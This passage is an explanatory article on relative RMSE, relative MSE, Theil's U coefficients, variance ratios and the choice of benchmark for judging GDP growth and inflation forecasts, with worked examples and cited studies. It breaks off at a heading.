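# Relative RMSE and relative MSE as measures of forecast skill for macroeconomic series

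## What do relative RMSE and relative MSE measure?

Relative mean squared error (relative MSE) and its square root (relative RMSE) measure forecast accuracy by comparing the errors of one set of forecasts with those of another, usually much simpler, set for the same outcomes. Economists use them to judge forecasts of GDP growth, inflation and unemployment, often against a simple rule such as "next quarter will be like the last one". Both measures equal one when the two sets of forecasts were equally accurate. Economists commonly read a value below one as a sign of skill, but how much skill it indicates depends on the forecasts and outcomes used to calculate the ratio.

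### From forecast errors to RMSE

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If GDP grew by 3.0% and the forecast was 2.2%, the error is 0.8 percentage points. Judging a forecaster requires many such errors, and the periods they come from make up the evaluation sample. The forecasts in the sample should have the same horizon, which is the number of periods between when a forecast is made and the period it predicts, because errors tend to grow as the horizon lengthens. For example, sample results for US gross national product in Estima's manual for its econometrics package RATS show the typical error rising from 0.006 one period ahead to 0.030 six periods ahead.

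The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of the squared errors. For T errors e₁ to e_T:

MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + e_T²) / T

Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. It also gives one large error more weight than several small ones with the same total. A teaching example in Economics Network's *Understanding the construction and interpretation of forecast evaluation statistics* compares two sets of errors that each total 10. The set that includes an error of 7 has an MSE of 7.43, compared with 2.57 for the other. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, thought this extra weight on large errors was reasonable enough for economics.

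The MSE of a growth forecast is in squared percentage points, which are hard to interpret. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in percentage points. In *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, Diebold and Lopez (1995) give this as the reason for taking the root.

Two RMSEs in percentage points are still hard to compare. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, evaluated forecasts by the economists whom the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys each quarter. Over 1985 to 2007, their RMSE for the current quarter was 1.40 percentage points for real GDP growth and 0.12 for the unemployment rate. This difference doesn't measure skill alone, because the unemployment rate moves slowly and the panelists had probably seen its value for the first month of the quarter before they replied. The GDP figure also depends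 on the convention of expressing growth at an annual rate. At a quarterly rate, the same forecasts would have an RMSE of about 0.35.

Pooling many series makes matters worse. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, describe an example from the M-competition, a forecasting contest with 1,001 series. Zellner had declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield then reexamined the data and found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 had little effect.

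### Dividing by a benchmark

The usual remedy is to divide by the error of a second forecast of the same series, the benchmark:

relative MSE = MSE of the forecast / MSE of the benchmark

relative RMSE = RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of the benchmark = √(relative MSE)

skill score = 1 − relative MSE

A change of units multiplies every error by a constant c. This multiplies both MSEs by c² and both RMSEs by c, so the constant cancels and the ratio has no units. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, describe relative measures as an attempt to remove the scale of the data, and add that these measures require several forecasts of the same series.

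The skill score, which also goes by the name out-of-sample R-squared, is the share of the benchmark's MSE that the forecast got rid of. It cannot exceed one, but it has no floor. Converting between the three measures takes only a square or a root:

| Relative RMSE | Relative MSE | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
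| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.10 | 1.21 | −0.21 |

If the relative RMSE is 1 − x and x is small, the relative MSE is about 1 − 2x, so a small gain looks about twice as large in relative MSE as in relative RMSE. An author can therefore make a modest improvement look bigger by reporting the skill score, which is based on MSE.

Three benchmarks are common in work on GDP. The no-change forecast, or random-walk forecast, repeats the latest observed value. The mean forecast is the historical average up to that point, and the autoregressive forecast comes from a regression of the series on its own past values. Some tables divide by the variance of the series instead, which gives a related ratio with a different interpretation. The same errors give a different ratio against each benchmark, so a relative RMSE means little unless the benchmark is named. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of forecasts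 for Singapore's GDP growth, compares every model with a random walk, an autoregression on three past values and a dynamic factor model, which condenses many indicators into a few common movements. Each model therefore has three valid relative RMSEs.

### A worked example

Suppose an economy grew by 2.0% in the quarter before the evaluation sample begins, and the benchmark is the no-change forecast. The figures are invented and in percent.

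| Quarter | Outcome | Forecast | Error | Squared error | No-change forecast | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 2.56 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
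| Sum | | | | 7.68 | | | 12.00 |

Dividing the sums by six gives an MSE of 1.28 for the forecast and 2.00 for the benchmark. The RMSEs are 1.13 and 1.41 percentage points. The relative MSE is 1.28 / 2.00 = 0.64, the relative RMSE is 0.80 and the skill score is 0.36. In basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), the MSEs would be 12,800 and 20,000, and their ratio would still be 0.64.

Both measures average the squared errors before dividing. Dividing the squared errors quarter by quarter and then averaging the six ratios gives a different quantity, here 0.46. That quantity is fragile, because a single quarter in which the no-change forecast was exactly right would put a zero in a denominator. Armstrong and Collopy point out this weakness in ratios of individual errors. Averaging first avoids it but lets a few large errors sway the result. Here the fourth quarter alone accounts for more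 than half of the forecast's total squared error.

A relative MSE of 0.64 means that, over these six quarters, the forecast's average squared error was 36% smaller than that of the no-change benchmark. A value of one would mean that the averages were equal, even if the two forecasts had differed every quarter, and a value above one would mean that the benchmark's average was smaller. A forecast can have a relative MSE below one and still be less accurate than the benchmark in most quarters. If a forecast misses by 2 points in each of six quarters, while the benchmark misses by 1 point in five of them and by 5 points in the last, the sums of squared errors are 24 and 30. The relative MSE is 0.80, although the benchmark is closer in five of the six quarters.

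Notes to published tables often make a slightly stronger claim. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) reports RMSEs relative to a random walk and interprets a number below 1 as meaning that "the competing model outperforms the benchmark". The past tense "outperformed" would be safer, since the number describes only one past period. Very small differences should be interpreted with common sense. *Probabilistic Seasonality* (2026) compares a forecasting method called AutoGP with X-13, the US Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment program, and treats a ratio of 1.004 for retail sales as essentially a tie.

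### Which GDP growth?

The target, the series being forecast, needs to be specified as carefully as the benchmark, because "GDP growth" can refer to several series. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives formulas for two of them. Quarter-on-quarter growth is the level of GDP in one quarter divided by the level in the quarter before, minus one. Annualised growth raises the same quotient to the fourth power before subtracting one, which gives the amount GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. In the BEA's example, real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion to $10,597.1 billion in late 2003, which is 1.0% at a quarterly rate and 4.0% at an annual rate. Year-on-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Yearly forecasts often refer to a fourth form, the change between the average levels of two calendar years, which Gigafact's *Is there a single value of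 GDP growth* (2021) also describes.

Growth figures for the same quarter can differ widely depending on the form used. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (A191RL1Q225SBEA)* (2026) was 3.4% at an annual rate, or 0.8% quarter on quarter. Chaining it with the three quarters before it (0.2%, 2.5% and 2.2%, all at annual rates) gives year-on-year growth of about 2.1%.

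Annualising quarterly growth multiplies both RMSEs by about four, so it barely changes the relative RMSE. Year-on-year growth is a different target. Each value covers four quarterly changes and shares three of them with the previous value, which makes the series much smoother, so relative RMSEs for quarterly and year-on-year growth are not interchangeable.

Statistical agencies also revise their figures, so anyone evaluating a forecast has to choose which published version to treat as the outcome. Stark's RMSE of 1.40 points for current-quarter GDP growth uses the first release. Measured against the figures published one quarter later, the same forecasts had an RMSE of 1.68 points.

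Three properties of a target series affect how hard it is to forecast and how well a simple benchmark does. One is its variance, the average squared distance of the series from its mean; the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. In DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP) (line 1)* (2026), annualised US GDP growth from 1947 to early 2026 has a mean of 3.2% and a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, so its variance is about 20 squared percentage points.

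Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, here the value one period before. When it is near one, a high value usually follows another high value. When it is near zero, the last value is almost no help in predicting the next, and when it is below zero, the series tends to swing back across its mean. *Measuring Colombia's Informal Output* (2026) reports an autocorrelation of −0.13 for quarterly GDP growth and 0.99 for a transformed measure of the informality rate. Repeating the last value is therefore a sensible forecast for the informality measure but a poor one for GDP growth.

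A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. The level of GDP is not stationary, because it trends upward. Its growth rate is closer to stationary, which is one reason to forecast growth instead. Estima warns that when a series has a strong trend, almost any reasonable method will score well below one against a no-change forecast. In its sample results for gross national product, the ratio is about 0.6 at each of the first six horizons.

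### Two coefficients called U

The idea of scoring economic forecasts by a ratio owes much to the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil. He proposed two such measures, in books of 1958 and 1966, and gave both the symbol U. Signorell, in *Theil's U Index of Inequality*, the documentation of a function in the statistical language R, traces the confusion to this. Later writers call them U1 and U2. The formula for the first, as in macroforecast's *theil_u1*, a page of software documentation, is

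U1 = RMSE / (√(average squared outcome) + √(average squared forecast))

It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1, and no benchmark enters into it. The second is

U2 = RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of the no-change forecast

which is simply a relative RMSE with one particular benchmark. Theil wrote the 1966 version in terms of predicted and actual changes. It comes to the same thing, because a no-change forecast predicts a change of zero and its error is then the whole of the actual change.

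U1 fell out of favour because it can rank worse forecasts above better ones. Its denominator includes the forecasts, so large forecasts increase the denominator and lower the coefficient. Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives an example in which the outcomes alternate between −1 and 1. One forecaster predicts zero in nearly every period and has an MSE of 0.98. The other always predicts three times the outcome, is further off in every period, and has an MSE of 4. U1 is 0.96 for the first forecaster and 0.50 for the second, so the worse forecaster gets the better score. U2 ranks them correctly, at 0.50 and 1.00. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, recalls that Granger and Newbold made the general objection in 1973 that a criterion of this kind does not always rise when squared errors rise.

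U1 also depends on the level of the series. According to Signorell, Theil left open whether to apply it to levels or to changes. The choice matters because an RMSE of 1.13 on an index near 100 gives a U1 of about 0.006, and almost any forecast of such an index would look excellent.

Both versions are still in use. Economics Network names one well-known textbook that presents only U1 and another that discusses only U2. EViews' *Forecast Evaluation*, from the manual of a widely used econometrics program, lists a "Theil Inequality Coefficient" without labelling it U1 or U2. Diebold and Lopez define Theil's U as a ratio of MSEs, without the root. The title of macroforecast's *theil_u2* also calls it a ratio of MSEs, but the formula below it takes the root. The "Theil's U" of the forecasts in the six-quarter example above is therefore 0.22 as U1, 0.80 as U2, or 0.64 as a ratio of MSEs. Oracle's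 *Theil's U* describes a value below one as "better than guessing", but the comparison is with the no-change forecast, which is not a guess and is hard to beat for some economic series.

Confusion over whether the square root was taken also arises with measures other than Theil's coefficients. A ratio of 0.81 labelled "relative error" could be a relative MSE, in which case the RMSE is 10% lower than the benchmark's, or a relative RMSE, in which case it is 19% lower. Where a table also gives the raw errors, readers can divide them to find out which ratio it reports. *Probabilistic Seasonality* lists RMSEs of 0.124 and 0.157 for housing starts and a ratio of 0.789. This is a relative RMSE, since it equals 0.124/0.157, allowing for rounding. The relative MSE would have been 0.62.

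## What does dividing by the target's variance show?

Dividing a forecast's MSE by the variance of the target gives the variance ratio, which is a relative MSE with the mean of the series as benchmark. A forecaster who states that mean every quarter misses each outcome by its distance from the mean, and the average of the squared distances is the variance. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, calls someone who forecasts this way an unconditional forecaster. The square root of the variance ratio, which is the RMSE divided by the standard deviation, is the matching relative RMSE.

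The mean can be a much harder benchmark to beat than the latest value. In the six-quarter example above, the outcomes average 2.5% and have a variance of 0.92. The forecasts had an MSE of 1.28, so the variance ratio is 1.40 and its square root is 1.18. Their relative MSE against the no-change forecast was 0.64. A constant forecast of 2.5% would have been more accurate than either the forecasts or the no-change benchmark. The forecasts also did poorly at identifying the strong quarters, predicting growth of 2.6% in the weakest quarter and 2.0% in the strongest.

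### When a forecast beats the mean

Write y for the outcome, f for the forecast, e = y − f for the error and μ for the mean of the series. Then

y − μ = (f − μ) + e

Suppose that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the forecasts. Squaring both sides and averaging makes the cross-product of f − μ and e vanish, which leaves

Var(y) = Var(f) + MSE

and so

MSE / Var(y) = 1 − Var(f) / Var(y)

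In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) derive this identity for what they call rational forecasts. The condition on the errors means that high forecasts are not systematically too high, nor low ones too low. A regression of outcomes on forecasts would then have an intercept of zero and a slope of one, the property Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed to test in 1969.

For rational forecasts, the ratio falls below one only to the extent that the forecasts vary. Annualised US GDP growth has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If rational forecasts of it have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the variance ratio is 1 − 2.25/20.25 = 0.89 and the relative RMSE is 0.94. A relative RMSE of 0.5 would require forecasts with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, nearly as volatile as GDP growth. A forecaster who stays between 2% and 3% every quarter therefore cannot get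 either ratio far below one, even with good reasons for staying in that range.

Movement only helps if it carries information. Without the condition on the errors, the MSE is

MSE = Var(y) − 2 Cov(y, f) + Var(f) + (mean of f − mean of y)²

If the forecasts are uncorrelated with the outcomes, the covariance is zero and the ratio is at least 1 + Var(f)/Var(y). For example, unbiased, uncorrelated forecasts with half the target's standard deviation have a variance ratio of 1.25 and a relative RMSE of 1.12. More generally, unbiased forecasts beat a constant forecast of the mean only if their covariance with the outcomes exceeds half their own variance. This means that when the forecast is one point higher, the outcome must on average be more than half a point higher.

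Even well-designed statistical models produce some uninformative movement in their forecasts, because their coefficients are estimated from limited data. Breitung and Knüppel simulated series that are predictable one period ahead but not beyond, and forecast them with fitted autoregressions. With 50 forecasts to evaluate, the variance ratio was 0.96 at one period and 1.03 at two, three and four periods. Ideally, the ratios at the longer horizons would have been exactly one. Part of the excess is due to estimation error, and the rest arises because the mean in the denominator is calculated from the evaluation sample and so fits it slightly too well. A statistical test is needed to judge whether a ratio of 0.96 reflects real predictability or chance.

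Real forecasts can nearly satisfy the condition and still do little better than the mean. Pohle examined the inflation and GDP growth forecasts of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Philadelphia Fed panel that Stark evaluated, and found no sign of systematic mistakes. Yet the forecasts were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle attributes this to a loss of information content, which in the identity means that Var(f) shrinks relative to Var(y).

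### From R-squared to a general measure of predictability

One minus the variance ratio resembles the R² of a regression, and economists have used it as a measure of how predictable a series is. Nelson proposed it in 1976. Granger and Newbold gave it in their 1986 textbook as

G = Var(f) / Var(y) = 1 − Var(e) / Var(y)

where f is the best possible forecast from the series' own past. The two expressions are equal because of the identity above. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, who build on Granger and Newbold, credit Nelson with essentially the same measure.

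G describes a series rather than a forecaster because it assumes the best possible forecasts. With actual forecasts, the two expressions are no longer equal, and Breitung and Knüppel warn that one minus the ratio can turn negative. For the six-quarter forecasts it is −0.40, while Var(f)/Var(y) is 0.05.

A common way to avoid negative values is to regress the outcomes on the forecasts and report the R² of that regression, which equals the squared correlation between them. This can be badly misleading. The six-quarter forecasts have a correlation of −0.73 with the outcomes, so the regression has an R² of 0.54, but its slope is −3.3. To obtain that fit, a reader would have had to reverse the direction of the forecasts' movements and more than triple their size. In *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts*, a study of the Reserve Bank of Australia's record, Tulip and Wallace (2012)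 object to the regression R² on similar grounds. Decision-makers receive the forecast itself and cannot correct it with coefficients estimated after the outcomes are known.

Diebold and Kilian generalised G by replacing the mean with a forecast made at a long horizon:

P(j, k) = 1 − (expected loss at horizon j) / (expected loss at horizon k), with j shorter than k

The loss can be the squared error or another function of the error, and the forecasts can use other series besides the target. P equals G when the loss is the squared error, the series is stationary, the forecasts use only its own past, and the horizon k is infinite, because a forecast for the very distant future is the series' mean. With a finite k, P also works for series that have no fixed variance.

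The random walk is the standard example of such a series. Each period it moves by a fresh, unpredictable shock with variance σ². The best forecast at any horizon is the latest value, and the error after j periods is the sum of j shocks, so the MSE is jσ². Dividing by the MSE at horizon k gives

P(j, k) = 1 − j/k

With k = 40 quarters, a random walk has a predictability (P) of 97.5% at one quarter and 90% at four. With k = 8, the figures are 87.5% and 50%, so two values of P are comparable only if they share the same k. White noise, a series with no autocorrelation, has a P of zero at every horizon because short-run forecasts of it are no better than long-run ones. The ordinary variance ratio is uninformative for a random walk because the sample variance grows with the length of the sample. As Breitung and Knüppel point out, Nelson's measure then approaches one regardless of how good the forecasts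 are.

Diebold and Kilian estimated P for postwar US investment, with k = 40 quarters and forecasts from each series' own past. For total private investment, predictability was close to 80% at one quarter (a relative RMSE of about 0.45), about 20% at one year (a relative RMSE of about 0.89) and essentially zero beyond two years. Among the components, changes in business inventories were almost unpredictable more than a year ahead, while the predictability of investment in structures was still above 20% after five years, although with a wide margin of error.

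These figures apply to the logarithm of the level of investment, in most cases around a linear trend. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, a study of factor-based forecasts, lists the growth of real investment and of real output among the series that are particularly hard to forecast. The level is easier because investment that is 10% above its trend this quarter will probably be well above trend next quarter too. A forecaster of the level gets credit for knowing that, while a forecaster of growth has to predict the change.

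Measures such as G assume that the forecaster knows the right coefficients. Galbraith (1999) dropped that assumption in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*. Forecast content is one minus the ratio of a model's MSE, including the error from estimating its coefficients, to the MSE of forecasting with the mean. The content horizon is the horizon beyond which the model has no positive content. Even a correctly specified model can have negative content at long horizons, when estimation error outweighs the little it could predict.

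### How low the ratio can go

The first-order autoregression shows how much depends on the series. In this model, each value departs from the mean by a fraction ρ of the previous departure, plus a shock ε with variance σ²:

yₜ − μ = ρ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

For ρ between −1 and 1, the series has a variance of σ²/(1 − ρ²), and ρ is its autocorrelation. The best forecast h periods ahead is μ + ρʰ(yₜ − μ). Its variance is ρ²ʰ times that of the series, so by the identity for rational forecasts

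variance ratio at horizon h = 1 − ρ²ʰ

The table gives the square root, which is the lowest relative RMSE that a forecaster could expect to achieve from the series' own past.

| Autocorrelation ρ | 1 period ahead | 2 periods | 4 periods | 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.933 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.436 | 0.586 | 0.755 | 0.903 |

With ρ = 0.3, a forecaster who knows the model perfectly reduces the RMSE by under 5% one period ahead and by 0.4% two periods ahead. With ρ = 0.9, the same forecaster reduces it by more than half one period ahead. If the two Colombian series mentioned earlier followed this model, the best relative RMSE one quarter ahead would be 0.99 for GDP growth, which has an autocorrelation of −0.13, and 0.14 for the informality measure, which has an autocorrelation of 0.99.

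A friend once asked Diebold what ratio of the errors' standard deviation to that of the series would be reasonable. Diebold replied in a 2015 blog post, also called *Measuring Predictability*, that no such number exists. In a first-order autoregression, the ratio's lower bound depends entirely on ρ and can lie anywhere between zero and one. (The post defines r as a ratio of variances but then computes R² as 1 − r², which is right only for a ratio of standard deviations.) Diebold and Kilian conclude that poor accuracy does not necessarily mean the forecaster failed.

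The bound applies only to forecasts made from the series' own past. A forecaster who also uses surveys, orders or monthly production may get below it. But some variance remains unpredictable even with this information, and its share of the total variance is the lowest expected ratio any forecast using it can achieve.

### Correlation, amplitude and bias

A ratio above one doesn't reveal what went wrong. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition in 1988 that does. Gómez, Barboza and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of indicators to evaluate the performance of climate models*, write it out with the sample mean as benchmark. In the notation used here, with r for the correlation between forecasts and outcomes and s for a standard deviation,

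skill score = r² − (r − s_f / s_y)² − ((mean of f − mean of y) / s_y)²

Dividing the general expression for the MSE given earlier by the variance of y and subtracting the result from one gives 2r(s_f/s_y) − (s_f/s_y)² minus the squared bias term. Completing the square then gives Murphy's decomposition. The squared correlation is the skill the forecasts could have achieved if their scale and level had been right. The other two terms subtract the skill lost through wrong amplitude and through bias.

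Suppose that growth averages 2.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points. A forecaster's predictions average 2.9%, with the same standard deviation, and have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes. The forecasts contain information, since they tend to be high when growth is high. But the skill score is 0.16 − 0.36 − 0.04 = −0.24, so they are less accurate than always predicting the mean. The table shows the effect of removing the bias and then shrinking each forecast's distance from the mean to 40% of its size. The last row gives the six-quarter example.

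| Forecasts | Correlation | s_f / s_y | r² | Lost to amplitude | Lost to bias | Skill score | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.24 | 1.24 |
| Bias removed | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.20 |
| Also shrunk | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Six-quarter example | −0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.02 | −0.40 | 1.40 |

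Most of the loss of skill came from the amplitude term, even though the forecasts varied exactly as much as growth did. That term is zero when s_f/s_y equals the correlation, not when it equals one, so forecasts that are only loosely related to the outcomes should vary much less than the outcomes do. The World Meteorological Organization notes in its *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* that forecasts with the same amplitude as the observations and no bias have positive skill only if the correlation exceeds about 0.5.

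Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose. Gómez and colleagues wanted climate models to reproduce the variability of the real climate, so they criticise the skill score for favouring models that vary too little, except when the correlation is high. A forecaster of GDP growth who wants small squared errors is right to shrink uncertain forecasts towards the mean, but such forecasts stay close to the mean and will rarely show a recession in advance.

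Newer versions of the decomposition group the terms differently. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) splits the average loss into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. For squared errors, uncertainty is the variance of the target, discrimination is r² times that variance, and miscalibration is the sum of Murphy's other two losses on the same scale. The paper compares inflation forecasts by professionals, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with those by ordinary consumers, from the Michigan survey. The professionals had the lower average loss, but the difference is typically not statistically significant, and calibration was similar. The professionals were significantly better at discriminating between high and low inflation, which the overall comparison had obscured. It is worth checking the sign of the correlation as well, because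 r² ignores it, and forecasts that are negatively correlated with the target, such as the six-quarter forecasts, can still score well on discrimination.

### Which mean should a forecaster have to beat?

So far the mean in the denominator has been the average outcome in the evaluation sample, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Tulip and Wallace argue that the sample mean is an informative alternative, and that comparing forecasts with the standard deviation around it can be an unreasonably demanding test.

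The algebra supports them. If the benchmark forecaster states some other constant m every quarter, the benchmark's MSE is

Var(y) + (mean of y − m)²

The second part cannot be negative, so the sample mean is the most accurate constant forecast for that sample, and the variance ratio is never lower than the relative MSE against any other constant. Murphy and Epstein (1989) found in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* that a skill score based on a historical mean needs one more term, for the gap between the historical mean and the sample mean.

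In small samples, even minor differences in the denominator matter. The WMO standard uses a cross-validated mean instead of the sample mean, so the benchmark for each year is the average of all the other years. With n observations, this multiplies the benchmark's MSE by (n/(n − 1))². Many programs compute the variance by dividing by n − 1, but Breitung and Knüppel divide by n, so that the variance is exactly the MSE of the sample mean. The next table applies several denominators to the six-quarter forecasts, whose MSE is 1.28. The historical mean of 3.5% is invented.

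| Benchmark | Denominator | Relative MSE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, variance divided by 6 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| Sample mean, variance divided by 5 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Mean of the other five quarters | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Historical mean of 3.5% | 1.92 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| No-change forecast | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The same six errors look like a failure at the top of the table and a success at the bottom. With 80 quarters instead of six, the first three denominators would differ by less than 3%, and the gap between the sample mean and the historical mean would be the only one left to argue about. (A variance taken from some other period is a different matter, and can change the ratio by much more.)

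The alternative is a real-time mean, computed from the data available when each forecast was made. Tulip and Wallace use average Australian growth from 1959 up to the quarter before the forecast, in the figures published at the time. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, similarly define forecast content relative to a mean that a forecaster could have calculated from past observations. This benchmark is fairer, but the mean is estimated with some error. If the series has no autocorrelation and the mean is computed from 40 past quarters, the benchmark's expected MSE is 2.5% above the variance.

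A real-time mean can also be too easy to beat. Suppose growth averaged 4% for forty years and then slowed to 2.5%. Ten years after the slowdown, the average of all fifty years is still 3.7%, which is 1.2 points too high. A forecaster who noticed the slowdown and predicted 2.5% every quarter would beat the real-time mean without predicting any upturns or downturns. This advantage looks larger when the target's variance is smaller. For annualised quarterly growth with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the 1.2-point gap adds 7% to the benchmark's MSE, and the forecaster's relative MSE is 0.93. For year-on-year growth with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap adds 64%, and the relative MSE is 0.61. Recognising a change in trend is a real achievement, but it is not what most readers have in mind when they hear that GDP growth forecasts have skill.

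Breitung and Knüppel chose the sample mean because it requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, which are usually all that an outsider has for a published survey. It is also a legitimate way to measure how much of the variation within the period the forecasts accounted for. Comparing the forecasts with a real-time mean shows whether they were better than what anyone could have said at the time, which is more relevant for judging a forecaster. Tulip and Wallace describe the two kinds of benchmark as very similar in practice, and the Reserve Bank's forecasts of GDP growth failed to beat even the real-time mean, so the sample mean's use of hindsight cannot explain that result.

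For inflation, another candidate is the central bank's target, a constant that everyone knows in advance and nobody has to estimate. Tulip and Wallace use 2.5%, the midpoint of the Reserve Bank's range. The drawback is that a relative MSE near one may then mean either that the forecasters were poor or that the bank succeeded in removing predictable deviations from the target. If policy has time to act and the bank can foresee that inflation will miss the target, it should change interest rates until the expected miss disappears. The remaining deviations should be unpredictable, so a forecaster who does no better than the target at a two-year horizon may be evidence of successful policy. If inflation instead stays away from the target for years, the squared gap adds to the denominator, as it does with an outdated historical mean, and almost any forecaster who has noticed the gap will appear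 skilful.

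## Why do most forecasts of GDP growth beat a no-change benchmark?

The no-change forecast of GDP growth carries whatever was unusual about the latest quarter into the next one. When a strike or a surge in exports distorts growth for a single quarter, the no-change forecast is wrong for that quarter and again for the next. Much of the movement in quarterly GDP growth is temporary in this way, so a forecaster can often beat the no-change benchmark by ignoring the latest figure and predicting the average.

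### The error of a no-change forecast

Let the target be stationary with variance σ², and let ρₕ be the correlation between values h quarters apart, counting from the latest observed quarter. The no-change forecast of yₜ₊ₕ is yₜ, so its error is yₜ₊ₕ − yₜ. This error averages zero, which gives

MSE of no-change = Var(yₜ₊ₕ) + Var(yₜ) − 2 Cov(yₜ₊ₕ, yₜ) = 2σ²(1 − ρₕ)

The first variance belongs to the outcome, and every forecaster has to contend with it. The second belongs to the latest value, and it enters only because the no-change forecaster uses that value as the forecast. If the two values are uncorrelated, this doubles the MSE. The mean forecast has an MSE of σ², leaving aside any error in estimating the mean, so its scores against the no-change benchmark are

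relative MSE = 1 / (2(1 − ρₕ))

relative RMSE = 1 / √(2(1 − ρₕ))

The mean forecast is more accurate whenever ρₕ is below 0.5.

Meteorologists also usually measure forecast skill against either climatology (the mean forecast) or persistence (the no-change forecast), as Murphy (1992) notes in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*. The best linear combination of the two, μ + ρₕ(yₜ − μ), has the same form as the first-order autoregressive forecast above, with an MSE of σ²(1 − ρₕ²). Dividing this by the no-change forecast's MSE, 2σ²(1 − ρₕ), gives a relative MSE of (1 + ρₕ)/2. The table gives relative RMSEs against the no-change forecast.

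| Autocorrelation ρₕ | No-change MSE / variance | Mean forecast | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 2.26 | 0.665 | 0.660 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 2.236 | 0.975 |

With an autocorrelation of zero, past growth contains no information about future growth, but the mean forecast still has a relative RMSE of 0.707, or a skill score of 50%. With −0.13, the autocorrelation of Colombian GDP growth mentioned earlier, the mean forecast reduces the RMSE by a third. The last column shows that giving the mean some weight improves on the no-change forecast at every autocorrelation below one. For a very persistent series, though, the improvement is small, and errors in the estimated coefficients can easily eliminate it.

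Dividing a forecast's relative RMSE against no-change by the mean forecast's, shown in the third column, gives the forecast's relative RMSE against the mean. In the six-quarter example, relative RMSE against no-change is 0.80 for the forecasts and 0.68 for the sample mean, so the forecasts' relative RMSE against the mean is 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18, as before.

### Year-on-year growth

The result is different for year-on-year growth because successive values overlap. If quarterly growth is uncorrelated across quarters and year-on-year growth is treated as the sum of four quarterly rates, two values h quarters apart share 4 − h quarters, so their correlation is 1 − h/4 for h up to four.

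A sensible forecaster of this series adds up growth in the published quarters that will still count and assumes average growth in the rest. If h quarters are missing, the MSE of this forecast is h times the variance of quarterly growth. The error of the no-change forecast is growth in the h new quarters minus growth in the h old quarters that drop out, so its MSE is twice as large at every horizon.

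| Quarters ahead | Autocorrelation | Mean forecast against no-change | Fill-in forecast against no-change | Fill-in forecast against mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The fill-in forecaster has no insight into the coming quarters, yet its relative RMSE against the no-change benchmark is 0.71 at every horizon. Against the mean, its relative RMSE is 0.50 one quarter ahead, because the mean forecast ignores three quarters of growth that are already known. A low relative RMSE for year-on-year growth at short horizons is therefore weak evidence of foresight with either benchmark.

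### Which variance counts

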